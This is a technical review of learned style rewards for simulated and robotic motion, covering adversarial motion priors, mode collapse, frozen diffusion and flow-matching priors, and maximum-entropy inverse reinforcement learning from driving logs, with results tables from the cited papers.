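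The replay buffer holds 100,000 of the agent's pairs, or about 24 rounds of training. It keeps the discriminator from fitting only the latest batch and failing to recognise faults from a few rounds earlier. Peng and colleagues don't report a test without the buffer, so its importance is less clear.

### How accurately AMP copies one clip

Copying a single clip is a useful test of AMP's reward, although AMP doesn't aim to copy clips exactly. Peng and colleagues trained characters on one clip at a time with no task reward, and compared them with characters trained by motion tracking, which rewards matching the clip's pose at each moment. They aligned the movements in time, then measured the average distance between the character's joints and the performer's, relative to the pelvis.

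| Movement | Error with motion tracking | Error with AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Cartwheel | 3.9 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Spin | 6.3 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Back-flip | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Side-flip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front-flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP for 18 of the 20 movements that Peng and colleagues tested, and AMP's error was typically about 40 per cent larger. They call the quality comparable, which seems fair for walking but generous for running and the back-flip.

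The character failed completely at the front flip and instead learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Shuffling can earn more total reward than attempting the flip, as an example with invented numbers shows. These experiments discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. If shuffling earns 0.5 per step indefinitely, its total value is 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. An attempted flip might earn 0.9 per step for ten steps, but if the attempt then ends in a fall, its total value is only about 7.2. A successful flip would be worth more than either, but the character has to fail many times before it can land one.

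Motion tracking can end an attempt as soon as the character strays too far from the clip, so shuffling earns little reward. AMP can't use this rule because it doesn't require the character to match a specific recorded pose at each moment. Tracking also did worst on the front flip, so the discriminator wasn't the only cause of the difficulty.

### The robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues used the same loss, reward and gradient penalty for a real four-legged robot, and their only recordings were the four and a half seconds of German Shepherd motion. At 30 frames per second, this is about 135 pairs of states, so each would appear roughly 156 times in a batch of 21,120. A large network could easily memorise so few examples. The gradient penalty probably helps, because it keeps the score from dropping sharply just beside each recorded pair.

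Training used 4 billion simulated steps, or about 4.2 years of movement, and took 16 hours on one graphics processor. The fairest comparison is with a policy trained on a hand-written reward with 13 style terms. Across four commanded speeds, both policies were off by 0.06 metres per second on average. The policy trained on dog clips moved slightly too slowly, and the one trained on the hand-written reward moved slightly too fast. But the dog-trained policy used 21 to 32 per cent less energy for the same weight and distance.

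The real robot changed gait with speed, without a hand-written rule for when to switch. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, it went from a pace, in which the legs on each side move together, to a canter, which includes a moment with no feet on the ground.

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy inherited the efficiency that dogs evolved. This is plausible, since the discriminator doesn't measure energy and animals change gait partly to save it. However, the experiment used recordings of one dog and compared the result with only one hand-written reward, so a better-tuned formula might be just as efficient. The task was also limited to following speed commands. The dog clips cover much of the motion needed for that, but they wouldn't cover climbing or getting up.

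### When the discriminator wins too easily

The reward is only useful if a slightly better attempt gets more of it than a slightly worse one. If the discriminator can always distinguish the agent's movements from the motion clips, every attempt scores about −1 and receives almost no reward, a problem researchers call saturation.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDM* that the discriminator can identify the clips by retargeting faults alone, such as sliding feet, even when the robot walks naturally. A fault that appears in all the clips is an especially reliable clue.

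Saturation can also occur when the movement is far beyond the agent's initial ability. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) moved a small four-legged robot by hand and recorded the motion of its body but not its legs. They found that the least-squares reward was nearly uniform around the recorded backflip. One reason is that the formula gives zero for every score below −1, so a bad attempt earns the same reward as a much worse one.

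WASABI instead uses a Wasserstein loss, which raises the scores of recorded motion and lowers those of the agent's motion without fixed targets. The reward is the score rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so it can still rank very poor attempts. The discriminator also receives up to 16 successive states instead of two. The table gives the distance between the robot's movement and the demonstration after the two are aligned in time, so lower is better.

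| Movement | Least-squares reward | WASABI | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 155 | 132 | 216 |
| Wave-like gait | 231 | 247 | 460 |
| Standing up on hind legs | 678 | 351 | 494 |
| Backflip | 814 | 477 | 878 |

The least-squares reward did slightly better on the wave-like gait but failed on the two hardest movements. Part of the difference may come from input length, since the least-squares discriminator for the backflip received only two states. However, Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately, and they argue that longer inputs make saturation worse with the least-squares loss.

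The WASABI paper also reports training on simulated demonstrations, with success measured by a hand-written backflip score. WASABI scored 0.36 when the discriminator received only the body's movement, compared with 0.12 for the least-squares version and 0.77 for a policy trained directly on the hand-written score. The paper describes WASABI's results as comparable to those of the directly trained policy, but here WASABI scored less than half as much. The least-squares version still seems reasonable for everyday movements, but acrobatics may need something else.

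Another remedy is to make the discriminator's scores less extreme. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) averages the scores of several discriminators to do this.

*PDM* instead trains a second policy to track the clips in the same simulator, then uses that policy's movements as the discriminator's examples. The examples and the movements of the policy being trained then obey the same physics, so the discriminator can no longer tell them apart by impossible foot sliding. A real robot trained this way kept the intended style while walking, climbed obstacles of various heights and performed a flip on command.

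The disadvantage is that the reward no longer directly measures resemblance to the recordings. If the tracking policy can't perform a recorded movement, that movement is missing from the examples. *PDM* also rewards each policy for staying close to the other, and warns that giving this reward too much weight can make the policies match without either performing its task.

### Mode collapse

With a large library of motion clips, the agent often learns only a few of the recorded behaviours. Peng and colleagues list this problem, called mode collapse, among the main limitations of their method.

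The reward would seem to prevent an agent from using only one of the recorded gaits. Suppose a library contains ten gaits in equal amounts. The one the agent uses makes up a tenth of the recorded pairs but all of the agent's, so f = 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, and the ideal reward is only 0.17. A pair from any of the other nine gaits would receive almost 1.

The policy learns only from movements it tries. To get from one gait to another, it may have to pass through clumsy movements that appear in no clip and receive no reward, and a fall ends the attempt. The real discriminator is also smoother than the ideal one, so it may penalize repetition less. A task reward can make the policy even less likely to find other gaits, because the first behaviour that solves the task gets enough reward to discourage further search.

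Mode collapse therefore adds to the gaps in a dataset, because the agent may fail to learn a behaviour that is in the library and passed every filter. Finding these gaps requires comparing the trained policy's movements with the library, since counting clips won't reveal them.

*ASE* describes a simple way to check which clips a policy imitates. For each of about 1,000 short runs of the policy, the program finds the clip with the most pairs of states that match those in the run, then counts how often each clip is the best match. The library had 187 clips, about 30 minutes in total, of everyday movement and of a gladiator with a sword and shield. Without measures against mode collapse, a large share of the runs matched one clip, in which the performer stood still.

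### Adding a skill variable

*ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings) tackles the problem by giving the policy an extra input, z, which acts as a code for a skill. The program picks a random z, and a second network, the encoder, tries to work out z from the resulting movement. The reward is

r = −log(1 − D(s, s′)) + β·log q(z | s, s′)

where D is now the estimated probability that the pair is recorded, q(z | s, s′) is the probability that the encoder assigns to the correct code, and β sets the weight of this term. If the policy does the same thing for every code, the encoder can't tell the codes apart and the second term stays low. A further term in training, the diversity term, makes the policy's actions differ more when the codes differ more.

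After this training, a second policy learns each new task by choosing a code six times a second, and the first policy turns the codes into movement. The table shows performance on five tasks, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best.

| Task | Trained from scratch, no clips | Clips but neither extra term | *ASE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Move at a given speed | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
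| Move in one direction while facing another | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Go to a place | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

Most of the gain comes from the encoder. Removing only the diversity term changed the results by 0.03 at most. Policies trained from scratch scored higher on four of the five tasks, but often by flailing with movements that appear in none of the clips.

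However, the encoder rewards skills for being distinct, not for covering the library. Ten slightly different arm swings could earn as much reward from it as ten different attacks. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) may have seen this effect in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, when they tried *ASE* on two hours of combat recordings, mostly from one kickboxer. The character stayed upright but kept making small, repetitive arm swings.

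*CALM* (Tessler, Kasten and colleagues, 2023) ties each code to a recording. An encoder turns a two-second piece of a clip into a code z, which both the policy and the discriminator receive. The discriminator estimates whether a pair of states belongs to the requested piece. When the request is for a sword swing, standing still earns almost no reward, even if it is common in the library. *PADL* (2023), which controls characters with written commands, uses the same kind of discriminator and counts recorded pairs from the wrong clip as negative examples.

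This helps with rare behaviour. A movement that makes up 0.03 per cent of the library still accounts for only about 0.03 per cent of requests, but the policy can no longer make up for not performing it by performing a common movement well.

Tessler and colleagues trained CALM on 160 clips and asked people whether the character's movements resembled the requested ones. The raters said yes for 78 per cent of CALM's movements and 35 per cent of *ASE*'s. The comparison somewhat favours CALM, because *ASE* was not designed to reproduce a requested clip.

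The gain in variety was much smaller. CALM scored 19.8 and *ASE* 18.6 on a measure of how well a classifier could match randomly generated movements to their source clips and how evenly those clips came up. The maximum is 160, which would require every clip to come up equally often and every match to be certain. Even the recordings might score far below that, because many clips probably resemble each other, but neither method seems to come close to covering the library evenly.

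Tessler and colleagues still consider mode collapse an open problem. When they asked for idle standing, the character sometimes made tiny movements that slowly carried it across the floor.

### Variants from 2026

The 2021 recipe is still used with few changes. *RoboStriker* (2026), on humanoid boxing, keeps the targets of 1 and −1 and the gradient penalty. *DAMP* (2026), on humanoid walking, also keeps the penalty, but adjusts the balance between task and style instead of keeping it fixed.

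Several newer methods divide the clips among separate discriminators. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging to train a robot to avoid flying objects. It has one discriminator each for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards, and uses the one that matches the direction the robot should dodge. With a single discriminator, a robot that always dodged left could still earn a good style reward.

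*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains a single policy to walk, run and get up. During training, a simple rule based on the body's orientation helps choose the discriminator, so a robot lying on the floor does not have to resemble someone walking. The finished robot runs the policy without the rule.

Dividing the clips is practical when the categories are obvious, but it brings back some of the manual work that AMP was meant to avoid, because someone has to sort the clips and write the switching rule. Each discriminator also trains on fewer examples, an average of about 22 clips per direction for the dodging robot.

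Tan and colleagues combine discriminators with motion tracking. They first train a controller to track all the combat clips, with an AMP-style discriminator supplying part of its reward. They train a second policy to reproduce the controller's actions from skill codes, and another discriminator helps organise the codes. When two simulated fighters used this policy and were rewarded only for hits and knockdowns, they developed varied attacks and evasions.

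Fighters trained with a detailed hand-written reward plus an AMP style reward mostly repeated punches. This is consistent with mode collapse, but the hand-written reward probably contributed, since fighters trained with it alone stood close together without striking properly. The evidence is also limited to example fights, with no measurements of variety.

### Why the discriminator is hard to reuse

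Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for each policy in their experiments. They thought that a discriminator could in principle be trained once and reused as the reward for every later policy, because the style of a walk doesn't depend much on the destination.

The discriminator learns to detect the faults of one policy at one point in training. If training succeeds, the agent's movements match the recorded ones and the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Its ideal score is then 0 for everything the agent does, so the reward is a constant 0.75. This gives the next policy no information about which of these movements is better.

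A new policy also starts by falling and flailing. The old discriminator was trained on such movements only early on, before they left the replay buffer, so it may score them arbitrarily. Because the discriminator is fixed, those scores are never corrected, and the policy can learn whichever odd movement happens to score well. Peng and colleagues add that the original task can affect what the discriminator learns. A discriminator trained against a policy that only walks forwards has had little training in recognising faults in turning.

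*ASE* reused its discriminator without further training, giving it a weight of 0.1 and the task reward 0.9. This made the movements smoother and less jittery. The reuse worked because the first policy already limited the character to movements similar to the clips, leaving little room to exploit the discriminator's errors. Reusing the reward this way therefore requires reusing that policy, which ties the reward to the same body.

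When a discriminator trained on motion clips supplies the reward, each new policy usually needs its own discriminator and, as *FMP* (2026) points out, access to the whole motion dataset during training. *FMP* and similar methods avoid both requirements by training a generative model on the clips in advance and then freezing it.

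## Using a frozen generative model of motion as the reward

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones like them. Image generators do this with pictures, and the same technique can produce short clips of human movement. Training such a model requires recorded clips but no policy, so a developer can freeze it (stop updating it) before training a policy.

Most generative models of motion don't output the probability of a movement, but they can correct a faulty movement. The size of the correction indicates how unusual the movement was.

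### Learning motion by removing noise

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged examples. The training program takes a short piece of a clip, adds random noise to all its numbers, and trains a network to predict the noise. Let x be the recorded piece, ε the noise, and a a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the recording survives. The network receives

x_noisy = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε

and outputs a prediction ε̂. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε̂ − ε‖² over many clips and many values of a. To generate a new movement, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

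Predicting the noise well requires knowing what recorded movements look like. If noise bends a walker's knee backwards, the trained network attributes the bend to noise, and it is right. If a simulated robot's knee really does bend backwards, the network still attributes some of the bend to noise, and now its prediction is wrong. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate x̂ of the clean movement, and rearranging the formula shows that

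‖ε̂ − ε‖² = [a/(1 − a)]·‖x̂ − x‖²

At any one noise level, then, the prediction error is proportional to the squared size of the correction.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. It mixes noise ε and a recording x linearly, (1 − τ)·ε + τ·x, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure recording). The network learns the direction from noise to recording and generates a movement by following that direction in small steps. The paths tend to be straighter than those of diffusion models, so flow matching needs fewer steps.

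The amount of noise matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an arm is at position −1 in half of the clips and at +1 in the other half, but never in between. An ideal network would make these average squared corrections:

| Agent's arm position | Little noise (a = 0.9) | Heavy noise (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, as recorded | 0.004 | 0.79 |
| 0, never recorded | 0.75 | 0.17 |

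With little noise, the unrecorded position gets a larger correction than the recorded ones, as it should. Heavy noise hides where the arm was, so the network's estimate is close to the average of the clips, and the unrecorded position scores better than the recorded ones.

With light noise, however, the network's output can mislead in regions with hardly any data. Diwan (2024), in a master's thesis on the NEAR method described below, explains that the training error is an average over the data, so these regions barely affect it. Adding more noise spreads the training examples into them. The noise must therefore be heavy enough for the reward to be usable while the learner still moves badly, but light enough for the reward to detect small faults.

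### From correction to reward

Noise-conditioned energy-based annealed rewards (NEAR) change the amount of noise as the policy improves. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, trained a network that outputs a single number, called the energy, for two successive states of the body. During training, the slope of this number has to match the direction from a noisy example back to the recorded one. The energy is then highest near the recordings and falls away from them, so it can serve directly as the style reward. (Physicists use the opposite sign.)

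The network covers 50 noise levels, with standard deviations from 20 down to 0.01 on standardised inputs. Policy training starts at the highest level, where even flailing motion should get an informative score. Training moves to the next lower level when the average reward has risen by a set percentage, and moves back up if the reward falls by that percentage.

Score-matching motion priors (SMP) instead use several noise levels at once. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, trained a diffusion model with 50 noise levels on windows of ten frames. During policy training, the program adds noise to the agent's last ten frames at levels 8, 15 and 22, and the frozen network predicts it. The reward is

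r_S = exp(−κ · mean of eᵢ/μᵢ)

where eᵢ is the squared prediction error at level i, μᵢ is the running average of that error, and κ sets how strictly the reward punishes errors. Dividing by μᵢ is necessary because errors are naturally much larger at some levels than at others.

Suppose the running averages of the error at levels 22, 15 and 8 are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and a movement has errors of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.70. Dividing each error by its average gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.5. With κ = 4, the value Mu and colleagues used for walking to a target, the reward is exp(−4 × 0.5) = 0.135. If the policy then removes a slight tremor and the error at level 8 falls to 0.40, the mean ratio drops to 0.4 and the reward rises to 0.202. A movement with exactly average errors gets a reward of only 0.018.

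If the running averages keep updating while the policy improves, the same movement gets a lower reward later in training, even though the network is frozen.

The flow-matching motion prior (FMP) converts the correction into a movement that one can look at. At every step, the program mixes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion with noise and then follows the flow back to a clean movement, usually in four steps. *FMP* calls this a projection. The result resembles what the robot was doing but lies closer to the clips. The reward is

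r_S = exp(−κ·e/ē)

where e is the mean squared difference between the robot's motion and the projected motion, and ē is the average of e, fixed after the first 50 million training steps. A setting called the projection time, from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the task, is the share of the robot's own motion in the mixture. At 1 the projection would return the robot's motion unchanged, and at 0 it would produce an unrelated movement.

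FMP differs from SMP less than it sounds, because SMP's error also implies a corrected movement. But SMP's correction is an average of all recordings compatible with the noisy input, which may be a blend that no person would perform. FMP's four steps produce a single movement. A developer can display it when a policy behaves strangely, or apply the reward to only some parts of the body.

### One prior for several tasks

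Freezing the model lets one motion prior serve several tasks. Mu and colleagues trained one SMP model on running clips from the LAFAN1 library and used it for three tasks. They compared it with AMP and with an AMP discriminator trained once and then frozen. The table shows each policy's task performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | No style reward | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
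| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Going to a place | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The gap between SMP and ordinary AMP may partly reflect tuning. AMP weighted task and style equally throughout, while the SMP policy for dodging used 0.6 for task and 1.2 for style. *FMP* compares policies on similar tasks and reports about the same task completion for all of them.

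The style can also be changed without retraining the prior. Mu and colleagues trained another model on the 100STYLE library, which has over 20 hours of walking in 100 styles, and gave the network a style label as an extra input, so changing the label changes the reward. They also combined the upper body of one style with the legs of another, and a character learned to walk with its arms spread like an aeroplane and its knees high, although no clip showed both.

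Policy training no longer needs the clips to compute the reward, but AMP also takes starting poses from them. Mu and colleagues generate these poses with the diffusion model instead. This worked about as well as recorded poses for walking to a target and for dodging, though some generated poses have overlapping body parts. For getting up off the floor, however, they started 90 per cent of the policy's attempts from frames of recorded clips.

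A small dataset can be enough. SMP used only three seconds of walking, jogging and running clips, which contained three speeds and no transitions. The resulting character could follow speeds from 1.2 to 6.8 metres per second and change gait between them.

### How a policy can exploit a frozen reward

Like a frozen discriminator, a frozen generative model extrapolates when it scores motion far from its training clips, and nothing corrects the errors that a policy learns to exploit.

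The clearest evidence comes from frozen discriminators. Mu and colleagues trained an AMP policy in each of 12 walking styles, then used its frozen discriminator to train a new policy on the same task. A separate classifier labelled 96 per cent of the movement from ordinary AMP policies as the right style, but only 21 per cent of the movement from policies trained with a frozen discriminator. During training, the frozen discriminator became less and less accurate at distinguishing the policy's movements from recorded ones, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors.

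*FMP* moved discriminators between two tasks, walking to a goal and steering, and got a similar result. It measured naturalness with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of movements. It scaled the distance so that two separate samples of the recordings are 1 apart.

| Style reward | Distance from clips, going to a goal | Distance from clips, steering |
|---|---|---|
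| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, trained with the policy | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AMP, frozen after the other task | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Policies trained with a frozen discriminator moved at least as unnaturally as those trained with no style reward. Frozen generative models did far better, but their policies were still about two to three times as far from the clips as those trained with an ordinary AMP discriminator. Unlike a frozen model, a discriminator that keeps training can learn to detect faults that remain late in training.

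It is unclear how often policies exploit frozen generative models, because the papers on NEAR, SMP and FMP don't count such cases, but the style test gives a rough indication. SMP averaged 96 per cent, and only one of its 12 styles, skipping, scored below 90 per cent, at 65 per cent. Ordinary AMP also had one style below 90 per cent, while the frozen discriminator scored below 90 per cent on all 12. Serious failures therefore seem uncommon on walking tasks, and some may not be due to exploitation. However, the classifier and the SMP model learned from the same library, so they may overlook the same faults.

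Precautions in the experiments may also keep the number down. For a task in which the robot carries a box, *FMP* computed the range of joint angles, pelvis heights and box positions in the clips, and ended any attempt that left this range by more than a margin. *FMP* states that the projected movement "is not meaningful" outside this range. This safeguard is easy to add and worth considering for anyone who uses a frozen prior, but it also forbids useful movements that nobody recorded.

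In another experiment, they trained robots to walk in 14 styles but applied the style reward only to the legs. The legs stayed close to the clips, while the upper body's distance from them rose from 17 to 735. The robots still reached their goals, so the task reward did nothing to prevent this.

Extrapolation can also help. The SMP character learned to jump out of the ball's way, even though the running clips used for the dodging policy contained no dodges. Mu and colleagues say the moves closely resemble human strategies, but they support this with video rather than measurements. When a movement was never recorded, we can't tell from the frozen reward alone whether a high score is a sensible generalisation or an error.

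### Natural movement at the wrong moment

A prior that receives only the robot's recent motion gives a perfectly natural forehand the full score even if the ball passed a second ago. The tennis experiment in *FMP* tests whether also giving the prior information about the task, called the task context, solves this problem.

The team reconstructed 500 strokes (285 forehands and 215 backhands, 24 minutes in total) from video of tennis practice and matches. A simulated Unitree G1 robot with a racket in its right hand had to return balls to a commanded spot. The task reward for the swing was positive only within about a tenth of a second of contact and near the right place, so it gave no guidance on the approach or the backswing.

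The task context was where the racket should meet the ball, the direction in which the ball should leave, and the time remaining until contact. All policies with a style reward observed the same information about the ball and the target. They differed only in whether the prior that computed the style reward also received the task context.

| Style reward | Context in the prior | Balls hit | Clean hits with the commanded stroke | Landing error | Distance from clips |
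|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 2% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | No | 3% | 1% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| AMP | Yes | 59% | 34% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| SMP | No | 2% | 1% | 8.3 m | 37.7 |
| SMP | Yes | 80% | 38% | 0.43 m | 17.9 |
| FMP | No | 7% | 6% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| FMP | Yes | 81% | 48% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

The AMP policy without context moved more naturally than the FMP policy with context, judged by distance from the clips, but it missed 97 per cent of the balls. Anyone choosing between the two on naturalness alone would therefore have picked the wrong one.

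The context made far more difference than the type of prior. FMP led SMP in commanded strokes by 48 to 38 per cent, but that gap is within the variation between training runs. Each figure averages only three runs and has a standard deviation of 11 to 13 points. A single policy learned both strokes in only two of the three FMP runs with context. In the third, the policy played a forehand for almost every command.

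The third run probably settled on forehands because the projection starts from the robot's own motion. If the robot swings a forehand when the command calls for a backhand, the projection can produce a better forehand instead of a backhand. To test this, the team fed recorded forehands to the frozen prior with the context for a backhand, and vice versa. At a projection time of 0.7, the projected stroke matched the context in 70 per cent of cases with one correction step and 24 per cent with 16 steps.

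They then trained 48 policies with different settings and measured how unevenly each one played the two strokes, from 0 (equally well) to 1 (only one stroke). This imbalance averaged 0.24 at a projection time of 0.2 and 0.73 at 0.8. More correction steps reduced it, from 0.65 with one step to 0.30 with eight. In the test with the frozen prior, however, more steps had made the result follow the context less. They attribute this reversal to the interplay of task and style rewards during training. The projection time therefore needs tuning for each task, ideally by training policies as well as testing the frozen model.

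Context helped less when the task reward gave more guidance. The box-carrying task rewarded the robot for each stage of lifting, moving and setting down the box. The robot put the box down at the goal in 43 per cent of attempts without a style reward, 55 per cent with an FMP prior that lacked context, and 83 per cent when the prior received the positions of the box and the goal. The 43 per cent figure had a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs.

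A prior that uses context needs that context for the clips as well as in the simulator. For tennis, people reviewed each stroke and marked the frame of contact, so the data were no longer unlabelled. A prior that depends on tennis targets is also of little use outside tennis. *FMP* reused one prior for two tasks, but that prior did not use context. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes plausible from relevant motion, but it avoids manual labels by learning which clips suit the current task.

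### Cost and stability compared with discriminators

One argument for a frozen model is that discriminators give unsteady rewards. Diwan and colleagues paused an AMP policy at several points and kept training only its discriminator. The rewards varied widely even though the policy was fixed. When they retrained the discriminator against the paused policy, it reached perfect accuracy within 75 updates, after which its reward was of little use.

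NEAR mostly did not give more consistent results than AMP, although the preceding argument suggests it should have. The table shows the average pose error over five training runs (lower is better), with the standard deviation between runs.

| Movement | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
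| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR's results varied more between runs for five of the six movements, and were clearly worse when it had only one clip. But its motion was closer to the recordings in smoothness for four of the six.

Switching between noise levels is a likely cause of the variation. Diwan and colleagues found that the reward often dropped at a switch, because some of the policy's movements lay outside the region where the new level gives sensible scores. NEAR also subtracts the policy's recent average from each reward, so its reward changes during training even though its network doesn't. The benefit of switching is uncertain. For the crane pose, it reduced the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but when the policy also earned a simple reward for staying upright, the error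 was 1.33 with switching and 1.23 without.

SMP seems to work better with a fixed set of noise levels than with random ones. Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times. With a noise level chosen at random each time, the error had a standard deviation of 1.07 around a mean of about 1.3, compared with 0.003 for the fixed set. This mattered for difficult movements such as a backflip, where the average position error was 6.9 cm with the fixed levels and 19.5 cm with random ones. Without the division by running averages, the position error was 27.9 cm.

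With both measures, SMP copied single clips as accurately as AMP. Each had an average error of 4.6 cm over six movements, compared with 24.6 cm for AMP with a frozen discriminator. Mode collapse remains a problem, and Mu and colleagues note that it gets worse with large datasets.

A frozen model doesn't necessarily save computing time. For walking, NEAR took 10 minutes to train the energy network and 15 to train the policy, while AMP took 18 minutes in total. If several policies could share one energy network, NEAR would be faster overall from the fourth policy on. SMP took 11.5 hours to train one policy for walking to a target with high knees, compared with 6.2 for AMP over the same 600 million steps, partly because the SMP model covered 100 styles and AMP's discriminator covered only one.

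At those rates, training 12 such policies would take about 143 hours with SMP, including up to five hours for the shared model, and 74 hours with AMP. Mu and colleagues found that SMP policies usually learn in fewer steps, but they would have to learn in about half as many steps as AMP policies to match AMP's total time.

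## Turning driving logs into a reward or a penalty

A motion prior scores how one body moves, usually with no others present. Driving is harder to score because other road users react to the car, the log doesn't record where the driver meant to go, and safety depends on events that rarely appear in the log.

Simulators often avoid modelling other drivers' reactions by replaying the surrounding traffic exactly as recorded. If the simulated car then brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the replayed car behind may drive into it. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *TreeIRL* that training in replayed traffic can make a policy far too cautious about rear collisions, while training among simple reactive cars can make it ignore them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against replayed traffic and found that they caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed test scenes,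 but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when the same policy controlled every car.

Without the driver's destination, the recorded choices are harder to interpret. A driver who slows before a junction may be about to turn. A reward model trained without information about the turn may learn to reward low speed itself.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and much of the work on driving rewards still builds on it. The designer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe a trajectory, such as how hard the car brakes or how far it strays from the lane centre. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(ξ), where f(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ and θ lists their weights. The method then assumes that drivers choose trajectories with probability

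p(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ·f(ξ′))

and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have taken. This is the earlier formula for demonstrations with β set to 1.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many rewards can explain the same driving. The method picks the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly, among those whose average features match the recordings. This way it assumes as little else as possible. The resulting distribution has the exponential form above.

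To find the weights, one maximises the probability of the recorded trajectories. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the direction of each step as a simple difference, so the update is

θ ← θ + η·(average features of the recordings − average features expected under p)

where η is the step size. If the model's trajectories brake harder than the recorded ones, the weight on hard braking goes down. The updates stop when the averages match.

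### One update by hand

Suppose a car approaching a red light can brake early, which is gentle but loses time, or brake late. The recorded driver braked early.

| Trajectory | Harshness of braking | Time lost | Probability before the update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early (recorded) | 1 | 3 | 50% | 88% |
| Brake late | 3 | 1 | 50% | 12% |

Both weights start at zero, so the options are equally likely and the expected features are (2, 2). The recorded features are (1, 3), which differ from the expected features by (−1, +1). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are −0.5 for harshness and +0.5 for time lost. Early braking now scores −0.5·1 + 0.5·3 = 1, and late braking scores −1. The probability of early braking rises to e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹), or 88 per cent.

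The update also rewards losing time. With only these two options, the data can't show whether the driver disliked harsh braking or enjoyed the delay. One remedy is to add options that lose time without braking more gently. Another is to fix the sign of each weight in advance. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) treats every feature as a penalty, so no feature can make a trajectory more attractive. In the example, this would hold the weight on lost time at zero, and early braking would rise to 73 per cent instead.

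With a single recorded choice, the updates never stop, because the averages match only when the predicted probability of early braking reaches 100 per cent. The study of mobility vehicles therefore also penalises large weights. With many drivers, the weights settle without this penalty. If 80 out of 100 drivers brake early and the weight on lost time stays at zero, the weight on harshness settles at −ln(4)/2, or about −0.69.

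The weight on harshness depends on how the publisher selected the scenes. Suppose a search for high accelerations keeps all 20 late brakers but only 20 of the 80 early ones. The two choices are now equally common, so the weight becomes zero, as if drivers didn't mind harsh braking. Waymo's search of its archive could distort a fitted reward in the same way, though probably less severely.

### From twelve features to neural networks

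The sum Z is hard to compute in practice because nobody can list every trajectory a driver could have taken. Most driving systems instead sum over a finite set of candidate trajectories and treat the one closest to the real drive as the driver's choice.

Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, learned a reward from driving logs for a Volkswagen path planner that produced about 4,000 candidate paths per planning cycle. Seven of the reward's 12 features described the car's motion, such as acceleration and the difference from a target speed, and the others covered things like distance from the kerb and the lane centre. Compared with weights an expert had tuned by hand, learning reduced the average distance between the planner's chosen path and a human drive on test segments by 22 per cent on straight roads and 4 per cent on curvy ones. The comparison probably favours learning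 a little, because the expert had tuned one reward for general driving while the team learned separate rewards for straight and curvy roads.

The experiment left out some difficult parts of driving. Rosbach and colleagues recorded static surroundings and switched off the detection of other objects. They also discarded any human drive that lay too far from all of the planner's candidates, so a manoeuvre beyond the planner's limits could not affect the reward. The features did not include collisions. The planner handled safety through separate constraints, and the learned weights affected only the choice among paths that met them.

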